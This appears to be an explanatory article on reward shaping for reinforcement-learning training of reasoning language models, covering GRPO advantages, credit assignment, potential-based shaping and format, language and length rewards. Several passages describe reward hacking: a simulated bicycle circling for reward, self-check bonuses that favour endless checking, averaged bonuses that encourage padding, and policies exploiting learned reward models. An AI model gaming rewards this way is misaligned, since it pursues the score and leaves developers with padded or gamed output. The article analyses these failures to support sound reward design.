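# Reward shaping for training language models to reason without human-written reasoning

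## Reasoning traces, outcome rewards and the credit problem

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers have trained many of these models to write intermediate steps before answering. The text between the question and the final answer is the model's reasoning trace, or trace; papers also call it a rationale, a chain of thought or a thinking process. One common way to teach a model to write useful traces is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more probable. The simplest kind of score, an outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Reward shaping adds terms to that score, usually to try to improve the trace as well as the answer.

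Outcome rewards are attractive largely because nobody has to write reasoning traces for the model to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that relying on human-written traces is hard to scale, and that a model trained to imitate people cannot find better ways of reasoning that people do not use. But a reward based only on the final answer carries very little information about the steps that led to it.

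### One problem and three ways to train on it

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that researchers still train and test on. In one of them Beth bakes four batches of cookies, two dozen to a batch, and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The worked solution, slightly reworded, runs:

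> Four batches of 2 dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. A dozen is 12, so there are 12 × 8 = 96 cookies. Each of the 16 people gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.
>
> Answer: 6

A person wrote that trace. The problem writers were told to explain their work as fully as they could, in their own style. The steps also help the model. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, without steps, accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

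A developer can use this problem to train a model in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the human trace, token by token. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several solutions without using the human trace, a verifier (a program that here only checks whether the final answer is 6) removes those that fail, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, but it trains on the failures too, making them less probable.

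*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, fits all of these methods into a single formula. Each method raises or lowers the probability of every token in some text according to a weight. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they set the weight.

| Method | Who writes the trace | Weight on each token | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human traces | A person | 1 | Question, trace, answer |
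| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not | Question, answer |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | The model | Positive for better-than-average attempts, negative for worse ones | Question, answer |

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

The weights in reinforcement learning come from a theory of decisions, so we first have to describe writing as a series of decisions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) gives the usual description. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state, and the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. The policy, written π, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the next token given the state.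 A rollout is one complete trace and answer sampled from the policy. The reward is 0 at every token except the last, where it is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to raise the average reward over rollouts. Computing that average exactly would mean summing over every text the model could possibly write. The policy gradient, which goes back to the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, gets around this by working from samples:

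∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the average reward, R is the reward of one rollout, the sum runs over the tokens in that rollout, and E is the average over rollouts sampled from the model. Each term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make token aₜ more probable in state sₜ. The training algorithm samples some rollouts, computes an update that raises the probability of every token in each one in proportion to its reward, and averages these updates. The verifier only has to return a number and doesn't need to be differentiable, so an exact-match check or a set of software tests will work.

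The unmodified recipe is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, failures contribute nothing to the update, and a success on a trivial question gets the same weight as a success on a nearly impossible one. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, an estimate of how well the model normally does. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the short proof that this subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to 0. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen token multiplies that sum, so it adds 0 to the average update.

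The remaining difficulty is to find a good baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice before GRPO, trains a second network called a critic to predict the expected reward from each state. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute needed for training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also argues, in its supplementary information, that the final reward is hard to predict from part of a long trace, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. In the paper's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default setting of λ, a parameter that controls how heavily the advantage estimates depend on the critic. At λ = 1, where they depend on it least, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO.

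### GRPO with numbers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. If rollout i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model attempts the cookie problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation of two 1s and six 0s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Two lots of 1.73 balance six lots of 0.58, and the advantages in a group always add up to zero in this way. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as Shen and colleagues do. Code that divides by seven instead of eight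 would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the general rule. If a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight the rule gives:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
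| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The algorithm strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly discourages rare failures, which seems sensible, although Shen and colleagues trace some statistical biases to the division by the standard deviation. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Mroueh proved that in an idealized version of GRPO with this penalty, the success rate on a question settles above the reference model's, assuming the reference model sometimes gets the question right.

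### Which steps deserve the credit

Under an outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, and Mishra and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the set-up. No reward arrives before the end, so the reward still to come is the same at every position in the rollout. GRPO computes the baseline once for the whole group. The advantage is the difference between the two, so it cannot depend on a token's position.

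One of the six failed attempts at the cookie problem might read "4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 12 × 8 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 8." Only the last step is wrong, but every token gets −0.58, so the update makes the two correct steps less probable along with the mistake. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which a solution that goes wrong only in its last step is penalized for its good steps too. Bad reasoning can also be rewarded. A rollout that reads "4 + 2 = 6, so each person gets 6" is nonsense, but the verifier accepts it and every token gets +1.73. Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed that some of their model's solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

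Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a rollout helped or hurt the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a step's credit as the difference in average reward between continuing from that step and continuing from an alternative step at the same point, with everything before it held fixed. The difference depends on which alternatives are allowed and which model generates the continuations, so two methods described as measuring credit may be measuring different things.

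A rough version for the failed cookie trace compares the chance of success before and after each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model would reach the right answer 25% of the time from the bare question, 60% after writing "8 dozen" and 90% after writing "96 cookies". After the wrong division, the chance is zero. The three steps then changed the chance of success by +35, +30 and −90 percentage points. GRPO assigns each step −25 before dividing by the standard deviation.

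Over many samples, GRPO reinforces correct steps more than it penalizes them, because they appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. The policy gradient guarantees this on average, and the group baseline does not change that. Uniform credit still makes learning less efficient, because the model needs more rollouts to separate the useful signal from the noise, and more still as traces get longer. Zhang puts a typical trace at about 500 tokens for problems like those in GSM8K and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, and judges uniform credit a crude approximation that works well enough on the shorter ones. In longer failed traces, it penalizes many correct steps. *InT* (2026) located the first mistake in failed traces and found that more than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th step, so in most of those failures at least 50 correct steps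 received the same penalty as the error.

Mishra and colleagues also studied how using one number per rollout affects the update. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured the effective rank of each group's gradients, roughly the number of independent directions that contribute substantially to the update. It stayed near 2 for groups of two, four and eight rollouts, although a group of eight could in principle supply seven directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups. The result comes from a single small model on easy problems. The proposed explanation is that rollouts for the same question resemble each other, so their gradients point in similar directions, but the experiment did not test this separately.

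### Groups that teach nothing

When all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all of them fail, the outcome reward gives no credit to any of them. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case. The outcome reward then doesn't change the model, even though generating the group took computing time.

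How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the question. If the model solves it with probability p, a group of G rollouts is uniform with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to explain why very hard and very easy questions both waste computing time. With eight rollouts and a 50% success rate, fewer than one group in a hundred is uniform. The share rises to one in ten at a success rate of 25%, about two in three at 5%, and more than nine in ten at 1%. It is also about two in three at 95%, because the formula is symmetric. More rollouts help, but with 64 per question, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, a question with a 1% success rate still yields a uniform group about half the time. If the success rate is zero, no number of rollouts will produce a signal.

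Mishra and colleagues count it as a benefit that training automatically concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability. That is fair, but the model also gets no training signal from questions that every rollout gets wrong, where it has the most to learn. The failures in such a group are rarely equally bad. One rollout may have misread the question in its first line while another slipped in its last, and the outcome reward scores both as 0. GRPO accepts any numerical reward, not only a verdict on the answer, so a reward that scored these two failures differently would give the model something to learn from the group.

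### What "without human-annotated traces" means

A human-annotated trace is one that a person wrote or corrected and that developers then use as a training target. Training without human-annotated traces excludes only these traces. People still write the questions and choose ones that a program can check, and the verifier needs a reference answer or a set of tests for each question. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data, for example, included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, but the company left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

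The definition also covers DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but not the more polished DeepSeek-R1 that followed, because its training began with traces that human annotators had helped rewrite in a more conversational style. The starting point matters as much as the reward. For example, the model in *DeepSeekMath* had already been fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions before GRPO training began.

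Pretraining text is by far the largest human contribution that the definition allows. People explain their reasoning in textbooks, forum answers and comments on code, and a base model (one that has had pretraining and nothing else) has learned to predict all of it. DeepSeek is unusually open about this in the supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its base model was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. DeepSeek says the data contained so much mathematics and code that the model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from other AI systems. DeepSeek's researchers credit the exposure to reasoning traces with the model's ability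 to produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning could then sort and strengthen. If the model never produced a correct solution, every group of samples would be uniform and an outcome reward would provide no training signal.

During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model went back over its work, and DeepSeek's researchers presented this as an "aha moment". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 runs in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens. Of 14 models that started from similar bases and were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 began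 using the word. In OLMo-3, whose developers release every stage of training, the word was almost absent after the main pretraining. It reached four occurrences per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, a later stage whose data included thinking traces, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate.

The finding is about the use of one word, and accuracy rose without that word, so the finding cannot establish where the ability to reason comes from. Format may also explain part of the rise in accuracy. The largest rise among the 18 runs was from 10.8% to 91.4%, but Kou and colleagues point out that the base model scored poorly under the prompt template they used.

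*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests this more directly by controlling all of the model's training data. It uses synthetic problems built from individual reasoning operations that the researchers could include or withhold. With the same amount of compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in the training data. The model's skills also carried over to a type of context only if pretraining had included at least a small amount of it. If real-world models behave the same way, a reward that works on one base model may do much less on another whose training data contained less worked reasoning, even when neither was given any human-annotated traces as training targets.

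## What reward shaping is, and when it leaves the goal unchanged

Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task's own reward to make the task easier to learn. If R is the task's reward and F is the added term, training uses R + F, but success still means a high R. For a language model, R is usually the outcome reward, and F might be a bonus for a promising intermediate step. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in the 1930s built up complex behavior in animals by guiding them through simple acts.

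The learner may collect F at the expense of R. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, earning reward on part of every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that leaves the best behavior unchanged. This form of reward also works for language models, but the way GRPO compares rollouts can cancel it completely.

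### Shaping, changing the task, baselines and KL penalties

Language model researchers use the term "reward shaping" loosely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), includes bonuses for length, format, style and readability, along with rewards for progress through a problem. Whether such a reward guides the model towards the goal or changes the goal depends partly on what the developer wants. A developer who pays for every token may want shorter traces, in which case a length penalty is part of the goal.

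*Length Value Model* (2026) describes a network that predicts how much text a model still has to write. A developer could penalize the model for each token, which changes the objective, or could use the prediction in the formula of Ng and colleagues, which rewards tokens that bring the end closer without changing which policy is best. The paper discusses both rewards only in theory and reports no training with either.

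A baseline, such as the group average in GRPO, differs from both because it is not a reward. A KL penalty, which limits the model's drift from a reference copy, does act as a reward. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give the version common in PPO, where each token receives a reward of −β log(π/π_ref). Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference copy assign to the token, and β sets the penalty's strength. Because π changes during training, the same text can receive different penalties at different times. The penalty also deliberately changes the best policy, which now gives up some task reward to stay close to the reference.

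### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. The added reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model training sets it to 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. For a language model, the potential is a score for a partial trace. A step earns a positive reward if it raises the score and a negative one if it lowers it.

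The theorem states that the optimal policies with F added are exactly the optimal policies without it. This holds for any potential, however foolish.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for tasks that end, as writing an answer does. Take a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N, with γ = 1, and add up the extra rewards:

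[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). (With γ below 1 and discounted rewards, it is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).) The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the question, not on what the model writes. If the potential is zero wherever a rollout ends, the extra rewards add −Φ(s₀) to every rollout. The average reward of every policy then shifts by the same amount, so their ranking cannot change. The bicycle would gain no reward by circling, because each lap would lose as much on the way out as it gained on the way back.

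The potential must be zero where a rollout ends, a condition that is easy to overlook. In Grześ's counterexample, a learner can finish in either of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, the final move yields 110 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so the learner picks the state with no reward. Grześ applies the condition to every state where a rollout stops, including when it runs out of time. A reasoning trace therefore needs a final potential of zero whether it reaches an answer or hits the token limit. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead sets the potential to zero at the question, so its added rewards sum to a bonus for the finished response.

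### A worked example, and why the term cancels in GRPO

In the cookie problem, if someone assigns a potential of 0.25 to the bare question, 0.5 to a trace that has reached "8 dozen", 0.75 to one that has reached "96 cookies", and 0 to any finished trace, the three steps of the solution earn +0.25, +0.25 and −0.75, which sum to −0.25. The final −0.75 takes back the 0.5 that the trace earned along the way and the 0.25 it started with, rather than penalizing it for finishing.

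The table compares this solution with two other attempts, one that gets the final division wrong and one that reaches the right answer through nonsense. We assume that the potential falls to 0 as soon as the model writes "4 + 2 = 6".

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Added reward at each step | Sum of added rewards | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dozen; 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
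| 8 dozen; 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 8 | 0 | +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 + 2 = 6; each person gets 6 | 1 | −0.25, 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The rewards for all three rollouts shift by −0.25, which lowers the group's average by 0.25 but does not change the standard deviation. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, the rewards change from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and −0.25, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. The nonsense solution still gets as much credit as the sound one, and the model still learns nothing from a group of eight failures.

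Summing a true potential-based reward over each rollout and passing the total to GRPO therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. If the summed extra rewards do change the advantages, they differ between rollouts of the same question, and the theorem does not cover them.

Even a small change in how the added rewards are combined can break the guarantee. If the developer averages them over the steps instead of summing them, the score of a three-step trace shifts by −0.25/3, or about −0.083, and that of a ten-step trace by only −0.025. Splitting the same reasoning into more steps then raises the score, so the reward encourages padding.

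### Credit for individual steps

A potential can affect training when the algorithm gives each step its own credit. The algorithm usually credits a step with all the reward from that step onward, since the step could not have influenced anything earlier. From a state s to the end of the rollout, the added rewards telescope to −Φ(s), so the credit for the next step is R − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on that step, it acts as a baseline and affects only the noise in the updates.

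*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved a matching result for Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward, the Q-value, for every action in every state. Given the same experience, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). This increase is the same for every action in a state, so it favors none of them. In PPO, the potential would act much like an initial guess for the critic.

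Several methods for language models use an estimate of the model's chance of success as the potential. Klassen explains why this is appealing. If the potential equaled the best achievable future reward, every state in the shaped task would have a value of zero, and the task would be easy to learn. However, knowing the best achievable future reward for every partial trace would amount to having already solved the task.

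It is tempting to credit each step only with its own shaped reward, and the two schemes give quite different results on the cookie traces:

| Step | All reward from here on, correct trace | All reward from here on, failed trace | Own reward only, correct trace | Own reward only, failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dozen | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 96 cookies | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
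| Final division | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

If each step is credited with all later reward, the good steps of the failed trace still get negative credit, and only averaging over many rollouts corrects this. If the model succeeds 60% of the time after writing "8 dozen", that step averages 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = +0.35, the same 35-point gain found by comparing success rates directly. Crediting each step with only its own reward identifies the mistake in a single rollout, and can provide a training signal even when every rollout in a group failed.

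The theorem does not apply to this second scheme, because the scheme drops the later rewards that make the sum telescope. If the potential is exactly the current model's chance of success, the average update still points in the right direction. With any other potential, the average update may point in the wrong direction, and the model can learn to write steps that score well whether or not they lead to correct answers. The first scheme does not have this problem, even when the potential is a rough guess.

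### A bonus for each self-check

Good traces often contain passages in which the model checks its own work, so a developer might add 0.1 to the reward for every self-check. A wrong answer with eleven checks would then earn 1.1, more than the 1 earned by a correct answer with none. The policy with the highest reward would keep checking for as long as the token limit allows. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reward functions that language models write for simple games and simulated robots. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, they warn that repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer episodes or a delayed ending.

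The bonus fits the theorem except at the end of the trace. If the potential is 0.1 times the number of checks so far, each check raises it by exactly 0.1. The usual argument that a learner gains nothing by going in a loop doesn't apply here, because a growing text never returns to an earlier state. The bonus fails because the potential must be zero at the end, and a trace with n checks ends with a potential of 0.1n. To enforce the condition, a developer would have to subtract every bonus at the last token, and the bonuses would then have no effect on GRPO.

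Kim and Yun describe a subtler version of the same problem. They train models to write proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step. Each step of a successful proof earns 1. In a failed proof, each step before the first error earns −0.05, and each step from the error onward earns −0.1. They show that for any single proof, one can set the final potential to zero and work backward to find potentials whose differences match these rewards. But the theorem requires one potential function for the whole task. A successful three-step proof would need a starting potential of −3, and a three-step proof that fails at its last step would need +0.2, although both start from the same statement. Kim and Yun therefore use the construction to interpret their reward and do not claim the theorem's guarantee.

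Rewarding at most one check per trace would stop the endless checking, but it could still change which policy is optimal. A policy that is right 90% of the time and never checks gets an average reward of 0.90. One that is right 85% of the time and always checks gets 0.95, including the 0.10 bonus for checking, so training would push the model toward the less accurate policy.

Keeping the bonus small does not help much in GRPO either. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, and two of them receive a bonus of 0.1 for containing a check while the rest receive 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, exactly as if the two had been correct. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages. The bonus therefore trains the model to check more often, using a group that would otherwise provide no learning signal.

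### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem on potential-based shaping compares policies and doesn't address how long a learner takes to find a good one. It therefore doesn't support the "5–50× faster" convergence that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the method's theoretical guarantees. Wiewiora's result implies that a bad potential can slow learning, just as bad initial Q-values can. In tasks where the learner has to reach a goal, initial Q-values that are too low can make search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards.

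The theorem also doesn't imply that training with and without the added term will end at the same policy. The ranking of policies stays the same, even among only the policies a given network can represent, because the same shift applies to every policy. But training follows noisy updates from a finite number of rollouts rather than comparing all of those policies, so a potential that changes the noise can change where training stops.

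Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, while *Length Value Model* recommends freezing the potential because the standard guarantee would no longer apply directly. For GRPO, the telescoping sum suggests that each potential must have the same value when it is added as when it is subtracted, and that all rollouts in a group need the same starting potential. Updating the potential between groups meets both conditions, but re-estimating it halfway through a rollout does not.

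Many rewards that developers add in practice are not based on a potential. Format bonuses, length penalties, rewards for keeping to one language and a judge's score for the trace add up to different totals for different rollouts, so they can change which policy is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems in which a language model writes the reward function, and advises designers to either use a potential or justify not using one.

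An added reward can be harmless even without the guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the work of Ng and colleagues by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task, and potential-based terms are only some of them. A format bonus can be harmless even if it doesn't preserve every optimal policy. If a model could answer every question correctly in the required format, the best policy with the bonus would also be a best policy without it. The bonus conflicts with accuracy only when the model has to give up some accuracy to get the format right.

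Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions, which did not have to be potential-based. In a small grid game where the player must find a key and open a door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time with a reward function that the model had revised after trial runs. In another game, where the player must cross a strip of lava, a reward function that the model wrote in one attempt cut the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, although results varied widely between runs.

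## Rewards for format, language and length

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting its text between the right tags. The second reward depends only on the form of a trace. A program can calculate such rewards by searching for tags or counting words and tokens, which takes almost no compute. However, they are usually not potential-based, so a model can collect them while getting fewer answers right. The extent of this tradeoff depends largely on the rewards' weight.

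### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's recipe

The prompt template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. DeepSeek left out any advice on how to reason, because it wanted to see what the model would develop by itself. The reward was

R = R_accuracy + R_format

with equal weights. R_accuracy was an outcome reward, based on test cases for competition programming and on the final answer for mathematics, which the model had to write in a set form, such as inside a box. R_format rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in the tags, so that people and programs could tell the trace from the answer. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had found that policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

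Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Human contestants averaged 37.8%. Taking the model's most common answer over several attempts raised its accuracy to 86.7%.

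The traces also grew much longer, although neither reward depended on length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and trace length jumped. The old limit had apparently kept the model from answering some questions correctly.

### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some of them mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages. An outcome reward gives a model no reason to avoid mixing, since the verifier checks only the answer. When DeepSeek trained R1, it therefore added a third term:

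R_language = (words of the trace in the target language) / (all words of the trace)

If 180 of the 200 words in a trace are in the target language, its language score is 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

The supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes an experiment with and without the language reward. DeepSeek ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The traces stayed consistent in language with the reward but gradually became more mixed without it. Accuracy on mathematics was about the same in both runs, and accuracy on programming was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek deliberately changed the training goal by adding the reward, and accepted the slight loss in accuracy because people prefer traces they can read.

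### Penalties near the token limit

Long traces are slow and expensive to generate, and much of their text can be redundant. Examples in *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) include repetition without new insight and continued exploration after the model has found the correct answer. But the jump in R1-Zero's accuracy shows that some long traces are worth generating, so a length reward needs a definition of "too long".

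*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes only traces that come close to the token limit. Training normally cuts off a rollout at the limit and scores it as a failure, even if the reasoning was sound so far. The researchers regarded these scores as noise. When they simply excluded the cut-off rollouts from the updates, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. They then added a graded penalty, which for a rollout of L tokens is

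- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if L is over 20,480

A correct answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1. A correct rollout of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone, so its reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At 20,480 tokens its reward would be 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

Adding the graded penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%, a gain of about one problem in a contest of 30, although the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. They added their techniques one after another, so the penalty might have helped more or less at a different point in the sequence.

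Training algorithms can also affect length without any length reward. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so each token of a long rollout counts for less. *DAPO* found that this weakened the penalty on long, repetitive failures and let trace length grow unhealthily. PPO may instead discourage long traces because, as DeepSeek points out, its KL penalty accumulates over tokens.

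### Comparing lengths within a group

A fixed limit treats easy and hard questions alike. Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead compares rollouts for the same question. As Yi and colleagues describe it, the reward measures each rollout against the shortest one in the group. A simple linear reward of this type is

R_length = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. If the rollouts range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the shortest earns +0.5, one of 3,000 tokens earns 0, and the longest earns −0.5. A hard question that needs 10,000 tokens incurs no extra penalty for being hard. However, the formula stretches small differences to the full scale. With lengths from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the longest rollout still earns a whole point less than the shortest. The shortest rollout may also be a wrong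 guess, so a developer might cap the length reward at zero for wrong answers.

ShorterBetter, the method of Yi and colleagues, uses the shortest correct rollout as the target:

R = α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × |L − L_target|

If no rollout is correct, the target is the group's average length. The researchers set β to 0.001, so the reward drops by one point for every 1,000 tokens above or below the target. If α is 2 and the shortest correct rollout has 2,000 tokens, that rollout gets a reward of 2, and a correct one of 3,000 tokens gets 1. A wrong answer of 500 tokens gets −1.5, so the reward discourages quick guesses.

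They trained two models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs. On four sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's traces became 62% shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points. On other kinds of tasks, the traces shrank by about as much and average accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Some individual results:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
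|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 36.7% | 53.3% | 11,382 | 5,288 |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | 66.3% | 75.9% | 7,414 | 2,580 |
| Olympiad (harder mathematics) | 52.0% | 50.7% | 7,762 | 3,410 |
| MathQA (word problems) | 83.3% | 85.4% | 3,442 | 980 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.6% | 49.5% | 8,683 | 5,228 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 68.3% | 63.1% | 2,126 | 535 |

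The token savings are convincing, but the accuracy gains are less so. The model attempted each problem only once, so a handful of AIME problems may account for the large gain there. The test also capped outputs at about 16,000 tokens. The original model averaged more than 11,000 tokens on AIME, so it probably hit the cap on some problems that the shorter traces could finish.

### When shortening costs accuracy

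The loss on Big-Bench Hard came with a three-quarters cut to traces that were already fairly short. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a similar threshold, with accuracy collapsing once traces become shorter than the model needs. Shortening traces may also remove useful work. Yi and colleagues had another language model label the sentences in the traces and found that the share of text spent on verification and self-correction fell by 14.1 percentage points. The traces became more direct, but a model that checks less will also catch fewer of its own mistakes.

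Training can fail if the rollouts in a group differ only in length. Yi and colleagues tried a version of ShorterBetter that differed only in groups without a correct answer, where the target was the length of the shortest rollout instead of the average length. Training collapsed within 100 steps. GRPO scales up whatever differences remain in such a group, so the model learned from these groups mainly to write shorter wrong answers.

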